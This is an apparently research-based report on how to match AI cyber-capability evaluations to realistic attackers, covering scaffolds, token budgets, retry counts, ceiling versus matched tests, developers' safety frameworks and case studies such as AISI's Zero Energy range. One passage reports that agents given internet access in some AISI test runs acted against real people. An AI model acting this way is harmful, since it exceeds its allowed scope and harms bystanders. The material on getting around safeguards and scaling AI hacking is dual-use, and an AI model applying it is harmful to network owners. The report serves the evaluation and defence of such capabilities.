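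Each company also has a limited view. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with other models. Google can draw on Gemini accounts and on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, which gives it a wider view of break-ins. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers might not appear in anyone's records unless a victim noticed the attack. Some of these companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), for instance, presents its findings alongside its defensive product. This may affect which cases a company publicises, though it is no reason to doubt the individual cases.

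Attackers' results also depend on the model they use. In the September cases, Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so the results show what the attackers' scaffolds could do with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The same scaffolds might do much better with a stronger model. An evaluator assessing a new model should use the incidents as evidence of the scaffold an attacker might have, and measure the new model's performance separately.

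Investigators rarely know how long a scaffold took to build, which is what an evaluator most needs to know when setting a development budget. A break-in in the second quarter of 2026 is an exception. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, Google found that a financially motivated attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours.

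The whole job probably took more than six hours. The attacker had prepared the agents' instructions beforehand, and writing and testing them could have taken days. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* also describes agents planning, building and carrying out the operation within the six hours, so that time includes work by agents that people used to do. An evaluator who gave a criminal team six hours of engineering and no prepared material would be testing a weaker attacker than the one Google observed.

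### Whether skilled teams would make the effort

Many attacks still succeed without elaborate scaffolding. Anthropic notes that the attackers in its September cases relied on familiar methods such as using stolen passwords, exploiting outdated software and phishing. A gang that already makes money this way has reason to build a hacking agent only if it brings in more victims or cuts costs.

Most attackers seem to use AI for simpler tasks. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that it is safe to assume all attackers now use AI in some capacity, but Google reported in May that they mostly used it for research and troubleshooting. Of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's sample, 560 used AI to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those figures end in March 2026, before ARTEX spread, so the proportions may have changed.

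Building a scaffold makes most sense for teams with many targets. Suppose it takes 300 hours to build and saves 10 hours per target. The team makes up the build time after 30 targets, about as many as GTG-1002 attacked. If the team can download a free framework and adapt it in 20 hours, it makes up that time after only two. A team attacking a single company might never make up the 300 hours, although a state agency could reuse the scaffold in its next operation.

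Some teams care more about stealth than speed. Google found that automated tools like exploit_agent work quickly but leave noisy traces. That may not trouble a criminal who plans to steal data and leave within hours, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has more reason to work slowly by hand. In some of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September report, a person directed every step.

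A stealthy team can still automate part of its work. The Russian espionage operation in the table used agents to monitor whether security products could detect its tools and to modify any that were detectable, while people controlled the targeting. An evaluator who tests only a fully autonomous agent could miss this benefit.

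## Setting the scaffold, budget and number of attempts to match the attacker

After choosing a reference attacker and finding out what that attacker can build or obtain, an evaluator still has to decide how long engineers may work on the scaffold, how many tokens the agent may use and how many times it may retry. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires, and an evaluator can turn most of these into test settings.

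Zhang's criminal group, for example, has five people and between $50,000 and $1 million. It can build software around a model but has only a basic grasp of hacking, and it wants results within a week. The table shows one reasonable way to convert these traits into a scaffold, budget and number of attempts.

| Setting | What decides it | Value for the criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scaffold | Skill with AI, and what others have published or sell | A public agent that the group has adapted |
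| Engineering hours | Number of people and time available | At most 200 |
| Security tools | Money, and the skill to use them | Free tools and common commercial ones |
| Knowledge of the target | Access, and time for research | What an outsider could find in a few days |
| Computing budget | Money, and the value of success | Enough that more would barely help |
| Number of attempts | The target's defences, and whether another target would do | Many in rehearsal, few against a defended network |
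| Further training | Access to the model's weights, and skill | None by the group, but possibly a model that others have retrained |

### Five people for one week

A group of five people working 40 hours each has 200 hours in a week. If the evaluators spent six person-months, or about 960 hours, on their scaffold, the group would need nearly five weeks of full-time work to match that. A test using this scaffold therefore wouldn't represent the group unless the group could get the scaffold ready-made.

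The group can't spend all 200 hours on software either, because it also has to choose victims, study them and turn stolen data into money. If it spends half the week on the scaffold, the evaluators' engineers should have 100 hours. That is enough for serious work, since METR spent two to three engineer-weeks, or 80 to 120 hours, on tuning for two models.

These figures depend heavily on the one-week horizon. With four weeks, the group would have 800 hours, almost enough to build the evaluators' scaffold. Professional evaluators are also more skilled and will get more done in 100 hours than this group would, although the group can narrow the gap by having a coding agent write much of the software. Engineers who stand in for the group should therefore use the same coding agents and keep their own security expertise out of the prompts.

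Extra hours may also help less than evaluators expect. In March 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents, with $7,500 in prizes for the easier one. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report the results in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

| Agent | Work on the scaffold | Easier competition | Harder competition |
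|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| One participant's modified agents | 17 hours | 19 of 20 | Did not enter |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | Off-the-shelf, with a prompt for CTFs | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |
| Palisade's own research agent | Built for earlier research | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 |

The easier competition can't show how much the 500 hours helped, because three very different agents all came within one challenge of a perfect score. The harder one seems to show a large benefit, but about two-thirds of its challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its setup for that. Claude Code may have lost mainly because it lacked a connection that an engineer could have added fairly quickly.

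CAI is also the free framework that a beginner used on the Austrian challenges. The criminal group could not have spent 500 hours building it, but could install it in an afternoon. An evaluator should therefore apply the limit on hours only to work the attacker would have to do itself.

### Tools and knowledge of the target

Security tools are usually easy to choose. The test machine should have the free tools that the group could install, plus any commercial ones it could afford and would know how to use. Evaluators can avoid some guesswork by letting the agent download tools, as an attacker's agent could.

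The evaluator needs to take more care with knowledge of the target, because most exercises supply facts that the criminal group would have to find out, such as which machine has a flaw. The evaluator can remove these facts from the prompt, or leave them in and shorten the group's 200 hours by the time it would take to discover them. The prompt could fairly include a working password in a test about a disgruntled employee, but that would be hidden help in a test about the group.

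### What an attacker can spend on tokens

Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or turns, partly to save money. Older models often stalled long before the limit, so raising it made little difference. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that the models released in November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

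AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular, its partner in the study, allowed up to 1,000 turns. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Improvement therefore continues for a long time, but each further gain takes about twice as many additional tokens as the last.

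An average attempt under the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $60 each, the criminal group could buy more than 800 attempts with $50,000. A hobbyist with RAND's lowest budget, $1,000, could afford 16 at that price, or about 100 at the average cost. Evaluators have to run dozens of tasks several times each, while an attacker may care about only one. Evaluators therefore often have less to spend per attempt, and a token limit low enough to fit their budget doesn't represent what a poor attacker could spend.

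AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of the budget by a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the hacking tasks that the model can complete with 80% reliability. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is rough, since the longest task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours. Still, an evaluator who used the smaller budget would greatly underestimate what the criminal group could do.

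AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week of work billions. Evaluators can use this to check whether a budget gives the agent a fair chance. No model finished AISI's 20-hour range, "The Last Ones", with a budget below 30 million tokens.

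Money starts to matter for the longest attacks. At the rate of AISI's most expensive attempts, a billion tokens would cost somewhat over $1,000, so a hobbyist couldn't afford one attempt at a week-long task. The criminal group could pay for about 40. Token prices keep falling, however, so the hobbyist may soon be able to afford an attempt.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that high inference budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while low budgets show how accessible an attack is to everyone else. On 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Even that limit is probably too low to represent a group with $50,000 to spend.

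Attackers also differ in when they would stop paying. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of three budgets:

| Cost of each attempt | Successes out of 10 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $20 |
| $5 | 3 | $17 |
| $12 | 4 | $30 |

A criminal who can choose among many victims would do best with the middle budget, but a spy who wants one particular network would pay for the largest because it gives the best chance against that target. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. That method suits a model of the criminal but would underestimate the spy's chance of success.

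Evaluators can work out the scores for smaller budgets from one large-budget run, as *Beyond Success Rate* does, instead of repeating the test at every budget. This works as long as the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller budget, which may not be true if it can see how much budget remains.

Larger budgets don't improve results on every task. On a defensive exercise in the same study, the best result came from a run that cost less than many others. Agents that spent more money often kept searching after they had missed the key piece of evidence. Evaluators should therefore measure how budget affects performance on the tasks in question, rather than assume that the attacker with the most money does best.

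### How often the agent may try

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 2%, five attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and fifty give about 64%. A model that looks almost harmless in a single run can therefore be dangerous when used by an attacker who can keep trying.

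Developers' tests differ widely in the number of attempts they allow. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a table by a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, records 12 attempts per challenge for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 10 to 50 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a task with a 2% chance of success per try, moving from the bottom to the top of DeepMind's range could raise the chance of at least one success from 18% to 64%.

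The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose an agent averages 2% on a set of 100 tasks because it solves the same two every time and can't solve the other 98. After fifty attempts at each task, it will still have solved only two. Applying the formula to its average score could therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. An evaluator can avoid this by running repeated attempts on each task.

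It also assumes that failure has no consequences. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, who then lock the attacker out for good. The chance of success in fifty tries drops from 64% to 17%, and further tries add almost nothing because an attacker who hasn't succeeded by then has almost certainly been locked out. A spy may also consider being noticed worse than failing.

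Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets where the effects of earlier attempts persist. An attacker can restart a downloaded program and study it as often as they like, but not a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. The researchers suggest counting many attempts for targets the attacker can reset and only one for the others.

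Real attacks often involve both. The criminal group could install a copy of the victim's software on its own computers, let the agent practise until something works, and then try it once on the victim. A matched test could allow fifty attempts on the copy and one on the real target. If the group will accept any victim, it can also attack fifty companies once each, which again gives a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

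The evaluator must also choose whether to divide the computing budget among several attempts or use it all on one. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks outside hacking. On a set of command-line tasks, dividing the budget among ten attempts raised the average success rate from 66% to 72%, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the divided budget. Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts, perhaps because they are better at recovering from mistakes during a long run. An attacker would use whichever method worked better, so a matched test should include both.

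### Improving the agent between attempts

An attacker can also use computing power to improve the agent. Wei and colleagues' experiment used eight chip-hours, which cost less than $36. The starting agent solved 58% of the student-competition challenges in a single try, and the best method raised this to at least 81%. After each failure, the model read the record of what had gone wrong and revised its own instructions for the next try.

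That comparison is between one attempt before the improvement and several after it, so some of the gain comes from trying again. But revising the instructions worked better than repeating the same attempt, so a test with many identical attempts can still underestimate an attacker who learns from failure. Since the model does the revising, even a novice could benefit if an agent did it automatically.

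Giving the agent more turns also helped, but with diminishing returns, partly because the agent got stuck repeating the same command. The AISI results suggest that newer models waste fewer of their extra turns than the 2024 model Wei and colleagues used, but their advice still applies. They recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

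Further training requires more from the attacker, who usually needs a copy of the model's weights. Wei and colleagues retrained their open model on just 33 of its own successful attempts. After five passes through this data, the model did better on challenges it hadn't seen. After ten, its attempts had become too similar, so it gained less from repeated tries.

Zhang's criminal group can't modify a model itself, so evaluators shouldn't retrain the model when they test what that group could do with it. If someone else has already published a version retrained for hacking, the group could download it, so evaluators should test that version too.

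### Matched tests or ceiling tests

Not everyone agrees that evaluators should limit themselves to what the attacker has. The alternative is a ceiling test, which uses the strongest elicitation the evaluators can manage.

The best argument for ceiling tests is that evaluators have often greatly underestimated what a model could do. Petrov and Volkov give two examples. Meta's benchmark *CyberSecEval 2* reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of software flaw, and a Google team then raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On the student-competition challenges that Wei and colleagues later used, researchers had reported at most 40% for GPT-4o, but a Palisade team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks' work.

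Palisade then made a similar mistake. It chose the 20 challenges in its easier competition so that AI would solve about half of them, judging by its own agent's performance. Four of the seven agents that entered solved 19.

These cases show that weak tests are common, but they don't all support testing with more resources than the attacker has. If one person did the five weeks' work on GPT-4o full-time, it took about 200 hours, the amount the criminal group has in a week. A test matched to that group might have found most of the improvement. If all four members of the team worked on it full-time, it took about 800 hours, and only a better-equipped attacker could have done the same.

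The second argument is that scaffolds spread, so a custom system that only its makers can use today may be freely available next year. This matters most for open-weight models, because people can keep using them for years. A ceiling test of such a model can serve as a forecast of what ordinary attackers will be able to do later. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can repeat a matched test every few months and tighten its safeguards if the result changes.

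Matched tests also leave room for self-deception. A developer that wants to release a model can assume an attacker with little money and time, give the agent a small budget, and describe the low score as realistic. A ceiling test removes that temptation because evaluators have no justification for limiting the agent.

A high ceiling score, however, doesn't show who would benefit. A government that saw only the evaluators' score of 60 on the invented 100-task test couldn't tell whether to worry about thousands of amateurs or a few expert teams. It might restrict a model that would have helped defenders more than it helped any likely attacker, or pay for safeguards against the wrong people.

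The two tests are therefore most useful when the ceiling test comes first. If a model achieves almost nothing with the strongest scaffold and a very large budget, weaker attackers will probably achieve nothing with it either, and the evaluator can skip the matched tests. If the ceiling score is high, the evaluator needs matched tests to find out which attackers could reach it. This order saves less work than it used to, because leading models now rarely score low enough on the ceiling test for evaluators to stop there.

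### What the rules ask for

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's code requires developers to match misusers' elicitation and to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools, prompts and training. State-of-the-art elicitation in effect tests the most the model can do. Developers must also match the way people are expected to use the model.

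A ceiling test also satisfies the rule on misusers for any attacker weaker than the evaluators, so a developer could comply without finding out what a novice can do. The clause on expected use may partly fill this gap, because it covers scaffolds that people already use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model. Commercial coding agents fit that description, and they are the scaffold a novice is most likely to have.

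The rule could be demanding when the attacker is stronger. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. One evaluator would have about 160 hours in that time, which is less than the criminal group has in a week, and would need some of those hours to design the test, fix faults and analyse the results. The code requires adequate staff and engineering support, but leaves developers to decide how much is adequate.

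OpenAI's April 2025 framework aims for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". This matches the test to the most capable attacker OpenAI expects, so it is close to a ceiling test. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, and retrains the model if it plans to release the weights. These choices suit an attacker who can get around safeguards, but they would overestimate what a beginner could do with a public version that refuses their requests.

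OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document from May 2026, keeps this rule. It also places a model in the second of three tiers for hacking if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A ceiling test alone can't establish such uplift. These rules may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the April 2025 framework.

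Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the rule closest to matching the attacker's resources. It says that elicitation resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". Microsoft could do this by spending as much as the attacker would, or by spending less and estimating what the rest would have added. The steady gains AISI found from larger budgets make such an estimate possible in principle. Estimating is riskier for engineering work, where one added connection to another machine might help more than hundreds of hours of tuning.

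Microsoft also rescreens its most advanced models at least every six months to catch improvements from tools and further training. This is a sensible way to deal with scaffolds that spread after release. But the screening uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, so it could miss a new public scaffold that helps only with hacking.

### A ladder of scaffolds

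An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two kinds of test by running the same model on the same tasks in a series of scaffolds, from the most widely available to the least:

1. a chat window, with a person carrying out the commands;
2. an off-the-shelf agent with plain instructions;
3. a free hacking framework, as downloaded;
4. a public scaffold that engineers have adapted in 100 to 200 hours;
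5. the evaluators' strongest custom system.

In the invented test, these might solve 10, 35, 40, 50 and 60 tasks. A novice who can install an agent but not a hacking framework would solve 35, and the criminal group would solve 50. If someone published the custom system in a form that anyone could run, the group would solve 10 more tasks and the novice 25 more.

Scores won't always rise from one step to the next. In Palisade's easier competition, Claude Code with a simple prompt solved 19 challenges, while the group's own research agent solved 14. The evaluator should therefore credit an attacker with the best score among all the scaffolds within the attacker's reach. To avoid rewarding luck, the evaluator can choose the best scaffold on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Wei and colleagues split their challenges this way, using 54 to improve the agent and 36 for the final test.

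Running the agents would cost about $3,550 for each automated step, or $14,200 for all four, assuming 71 tasks, five attempts at each and AISI's average of $10 per attempt. Engineers' time for the last two steps would cost far more. The evaluator can get the scores for smaller budgets and fewer attempts from the same records, so only a change of scaffold requires new runs.

The chat window is the hardest step to test because it needs human participants, and even RAND's trial had too few to measure most differences precisely. RAND's researchers did much better with an agent, so an evaluator with little money could reasonably skip the chat window if the main concern is people who can install one. Skipping it would be a mistake if the evaluator wants to know how many completely untrained people the model helps.

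A ladder is probably the best general compromise, but it doesn't provide the attackers' baselines. A state agency may also have something better than the top step, so that step isn't a ceiling.

The tasks must also be hard enough to show differences between the steps. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest of its narrow hacking tasks almost every time with only 2.5 million tokens. If a model solves everything in an off-the-shelf agent, a better scaffold can't raise its score, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that skilled teams gain nothing from building one. Tests of such models need longer exercises, such as cyber ranges with active defenders.

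## Stating the attacker and judging a published evaluation

An evaluator who has matched a scaffold and budget to an attacker should publish those choices with the score, so that readers know which attacker it describes. For example, the American consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap, so anyone who saw only the ranking would have worried about one model and overlooked what others could do with it.

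It is hard to separate the scaffold's contribution to a result from the model's, and AISI acknowledged in its study of computing budgets that it couldn't do so precisely. It is much easier to describe the scaffold and say who could get it.

### A statement for the reader

A useful statement of the attacker fits on half a page. The table shows a completed example for an invented study of Zhang's five-person criminal group. The model in that study solved 50 of 100 tasks.

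| Item | In the invented study |
|---|---|
| Reference attacker | Five people who want money, can build software around a model and know only the basics of hacking; one week and at least $50,000 |
| Scaffold | A free hacking framework that the group adapts, with 100 hours of work in all |
| Knowledge of the target | What an outsider could find in two days, with no passwords or list of flaws |
| Budget and attempts | Up to $60 per attempt; ten attempts at each task, each starting afresh |
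| Baseline | Similar teams solved 20 tasks without AI, and 42 with an older public model in the same scaffold |
| Date of availability | 1 December 2026 |
| Does not apply to | Novices, who would probably do worse; employees with passwords and state agencies, who would probably do better |

The two baselines show that AI as a whole adds 30 tasks and the new model adds 8. The scaffold needs a further breakdown, because "100 hours" could mean work that anyone can do or work that only an expert can do.

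| Part of the scaffold | How the group gets it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking framework | Downloads it | 4 |
| Commercial scanning tool | Buys it for $3,000 | 6 |
| Written plan of attack | Adapts published guides | 30 |
| Connections between the framework, tools and servers | Builds them with a coding agent | 60 |

With this breakdown, readers can update the result. If someone publishes the connections next month, only 40 hours of work remain, which one person could do in a week. The hours given should be those the attacker would need. If the evaluators' engineers took 50 hours and the evaluators assumed the group would need twice as long, the statement should give both figures, since the doubling is a guess.

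The budget is a separate item because an attacker can increase it without learning anything new, whereas building the connections takes skill as well as time. On AISI's ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no particular technical skill.

Sometimes evaluators can't safely give an agent everything the attacker has. AISI once gave agents internet access during a cyber test to mirror an attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls on internet access. An evaluator who restricts access for this reason should say so in the statement of the attacker. A real attacker's agent wouldn't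 have that restriction, so the score may be too low.

### Registering the attacker before the test

Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before they run any tests, and compares this to the pre-analysis plans used for randomised trials in medicine and economics. In such a plan, researchers write down what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so they can't search the results afterwards for a flattering outcome.

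AI developers could face the same temptation. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if the relevant attacker can use its model to solve at least 40 of 100 tasks. It tests the model in five scaffolds, from a chat window to its own best system, and gets scores of 10, 35, 40, 50 and 60. If it picks the attacker after seeing the scores, it can choose a novice with an off-the-shelf agent, accurately report 35 and skip the safeguards. If it had registered the criminal group as the attacker before testing, it would have to report 50 and add the safeguards.

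Developers can use Zhang's six attributes to register the attacker concisely, but the plan should also include the baseline. In the invented study, switching baselines after the test would change the uplift from 30 tasks to 8. Developers should still be able to change the plan for good reasons. For example, if a better free framework appears the week before the test, they should use it and record the change.

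Registration has limits. A developer could run the tests privately and register an attacker after seeing the scores. It could also register a weak attacker before testing and follow the plan exactly.

Outside auditors could help with private testing if they can see the records of earlier runs. Zhang compares this to audits under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, which mainly check whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, rather than whether each product is good. An auditor of attacker profiles could likewise check that the profile predates the first test, that its codes fit the written description, and that the hours match the engineers' records. That would catch errors like the mismatched codes in Zhang's example. Deciding whether the developer chose the right attacker requires someone who knows about real attackers, and even experts may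 disagree.

Zhang considers all this most urgent for open-weight models, because their developers can't correct a mistaken choice of attacker after release.

### What a grade of 75% means

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment by the outside organisation SaferAI, scores twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria, including whether the developer justifies its elicitation by what attackers could do. It gives a quotation, a reason and suggested improvements for each score.

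One developer earned 75% for a rule that matches the one in Microsoft's framework, so the grade is presumably Microsoft's. That is very high for this assessment. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

However, SaferAI graded companies' policies rather than their tests. It cautions that it looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that companies may not do what their documents promise. A developer with an excellent policy could still give its engineers only two days to build a scaffold, and one with a vague policy might test thoroughly. SaferAI also criticises phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Outsiders could more easily check a published statement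 that gave hours, dollars and dates.

### AISI's Zero Energy range

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", and lacks the planted way in that the earlier range had. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a route by themselves.

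Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with many security tools. The agents could reach the network but had no passwords for it. AISI told them only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
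|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval), but the result leaves little doubt that the newest model can usually break into this network.

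AISI wanted to know what models can do alone, and the range tests that well. To find out which attackers could do the same, readers have to go through the items in the attacker statement. Cost would exclude almost no one. At the median cost, a hobbyist with $1,000 could afford five attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50. The agents' instructions also gave them little hidden help, since they contained only the goal.

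They did have two advantages that most attackers would lack. First, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). A hobbyist using the public version would need a way around those safeguards that kept working for many hours. Second, a mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. All the runs were on the same network, so repeating them couldn't correct for this mistake.

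The network had other weaknesses that made it easier to attack than it should have been. It had automated protection but no security staff or AI responding to alarms, one of its Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and its software updates dated from before September 2026. As it stands, the result best fits an attacker who can get past the safeguards and already has a foothold in a network that nobody is monitoring. That could be a skilled team or a technically able insider, but probably not a novice.

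AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve on this result. It did not measure how much uplift the models would give any human attacker. If a professional team could break into Zero Energy in a week without AI, the models would mainly make that team's work faster and cheaper.

### Reflection's Beam

Evaluations of open-weight models need to be read differently, because the developer can't control how people run the model. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces the company's first open-weight model. It has one section on offensive hacking and another on an independent cyber evaluation by Irregular. Using an outside tester is good practice, but a reader still needs to know which attackers the tests represent.

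Beam has 501.3 billion weights. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they take up about 250 gigabytes, so an attacker would need at least four H100 chips to hold them. Few novices own such equipment, although they could rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. A criminal group with $50,000 could easily afford the rent. The statement for a model like Beam should therefore specify how the attacker runs the model, as well as how the attacker gets the scaffold.

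It should also say which version of the model the evaluators tested. Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests on average, but that covers several kinds of harm, not just hacking. As Zhang points out, people who have a model's weights can train away its safety behaviour, so a test of the released version applies only to attackers who don't modify it.

An evaluator shouldn't assume that novices using Beam with a free agent would make no progress. Reflection describes Beam as competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks as one of the models that solved RAND's challenges. Reflection's comparison is about general performance, so Beam may be better or worse at hacking than it suggests.

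### Agents that imitate state hackers

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) examines whether AI agents can imitate "advanced persistent threats" (APTs), the security industry's term for well-resourced, usually state-backed hacking groups. Investigators often identify these groups by their habits. The paper concludes that, with the right models and scaffolding, "individuals can now act like commonly identified threat actors".

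The evaluation used five attacking agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. Three were modelled on Russian groups, one on a Chinese group and one on North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each agent faced two different defending models on each of two simulated networks, for a total of 20 experiments. In each experiment, the AI defender started work 30 minutes before the attacker.

The attackers won all ten experiments on the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, all ten ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Between 55 and 80% of the techniques the agents used on the company network appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating.

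The researchers built the scaffolding themselves, and no individual outsider took part. The scaffolding was the Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence framework from Alias Robotics, the security company where most of the researchers work. It let an agent launch other agents to work in parallel. The researchers also wrote the prompts and gave each agent an entry point and objectives.

An individual could get some of this. Opus 4.6 is a public model, and the researchers based the profiles on public web pages, which anyone could turn into a prompt in an afternoon. Their framework builds on CAI, which is free. But the experiments don't show how well CAI would have done without the company's additions, and an individual would also have to find an entry point. The study is good evidence of what a security company can do with a public model. To support the claim about individuals, the researchers could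 have one person from outside the company repeat the ten company-network experiments with CAI as downloaded.

The claim may well be true anyway. Anthropic's case of a hacktivist who broke into at least 14 targets with an adapted public framework is better evidence for it, because the hacktivist worked alone.

"Act like" could also mean either leaving similar traces or being equally capable. The study is mainly about traces, but even there the evidence is mixed. All five agents began with the same techniques, and there was no agent without a profile for comparison. Many techniques are common to several groups, so such an agent might have matched some of the official lists quite well. None of the agents used custom malware or encrypted its communications with the machines it controlled, although some of the real groups are known for this kind of care.

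The evidence for equal capability is much weaker. The company network had reused passwords and few internal barriers, and every attack failed on the better-divided military network. One of the ten victories is also doubtful. The researchers defined a compromise as control of the whole domain (the central system that manages a network's accounts) or of at least three machines. Yet they counted one company-network experiment as a win when the agent took only two machines and got no further than the edge of the network. They counted an attack that took two machines on the military network as a marginal defence, because the attacker had got in after the defender's session ended.

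### Common failures

Five mistakes would make a published evaluation misleading about attackers, and a reader can often spot them without technical knowledge.

| Failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| No attacker named | The conclusion is about "attackers" or "anyone", but the method describes only a model |
| Attacker named after the results | The profile has no date, or first appears in the discussion of the scores |
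| Novice claim based on an expert's scaffold | The people who built the scaffold know far more than the people in the conclusion |
| Weak attacker chosen to pass | The score is low, the budget is small and there is no test for anyone stronger |
| Outdated view of what is available | Better public agents or models have appeared since the evaluators last checked |

Not specifying the attacker does little harm if evaluators only want to compare models or measure how independently the models work. It becomes a problem when someone uses the score to estimate risk. RAND's chatbot trial avoided this problem because Aguirre and colleagues chose to study people less skilled than expert attackers and recruited accordingly. Their results were imprecise, but it is clear which attackers they describe.

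Testing a weak attacker, such as a novice with $100, is legitimate, but a low score doesn't prove that the model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A matched test can support a narrower conclusion, such as "novices with this scaffold and budget solved few of these tasks". A developer's claim that the model poses little risk needs further evidence, either from a test of a skilled team or from a ceiling test with a low score.

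Views of what attackers can get may go out of date within months. Participants in RAND's trial, published in May 2026, had used 2025 chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues got very different results with Claude Code and newer models, so an evaluator who relied on RAND's trial might conclude too readily that difficult attacks are beyond novices. Open-weight models have also improved quickly. In 2025, AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking, and it found a smaller gap in later tests.

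Because the statement is dated, anyone relying on the result can check whether a better free agent has appeared since then, which takes far less time than repeating the test. If one has, the old score is probably too low for novices, but it may still be about right for a team that already had something as good.

### Whether the statement helps attackers

Some evaluators may hesitate to publish all this because attackers can read it too. Most of the statement is harmless, since a criminal group learns nothing from a description of its own size, money and free time. The breakdown of the scaffold is more sensitive. If four free frameworks exist and a group would need 20 hours to try each, an evaluator who names the best one saves the group up to 60 hours, more than half the time it has for the scaffold in the invented study.

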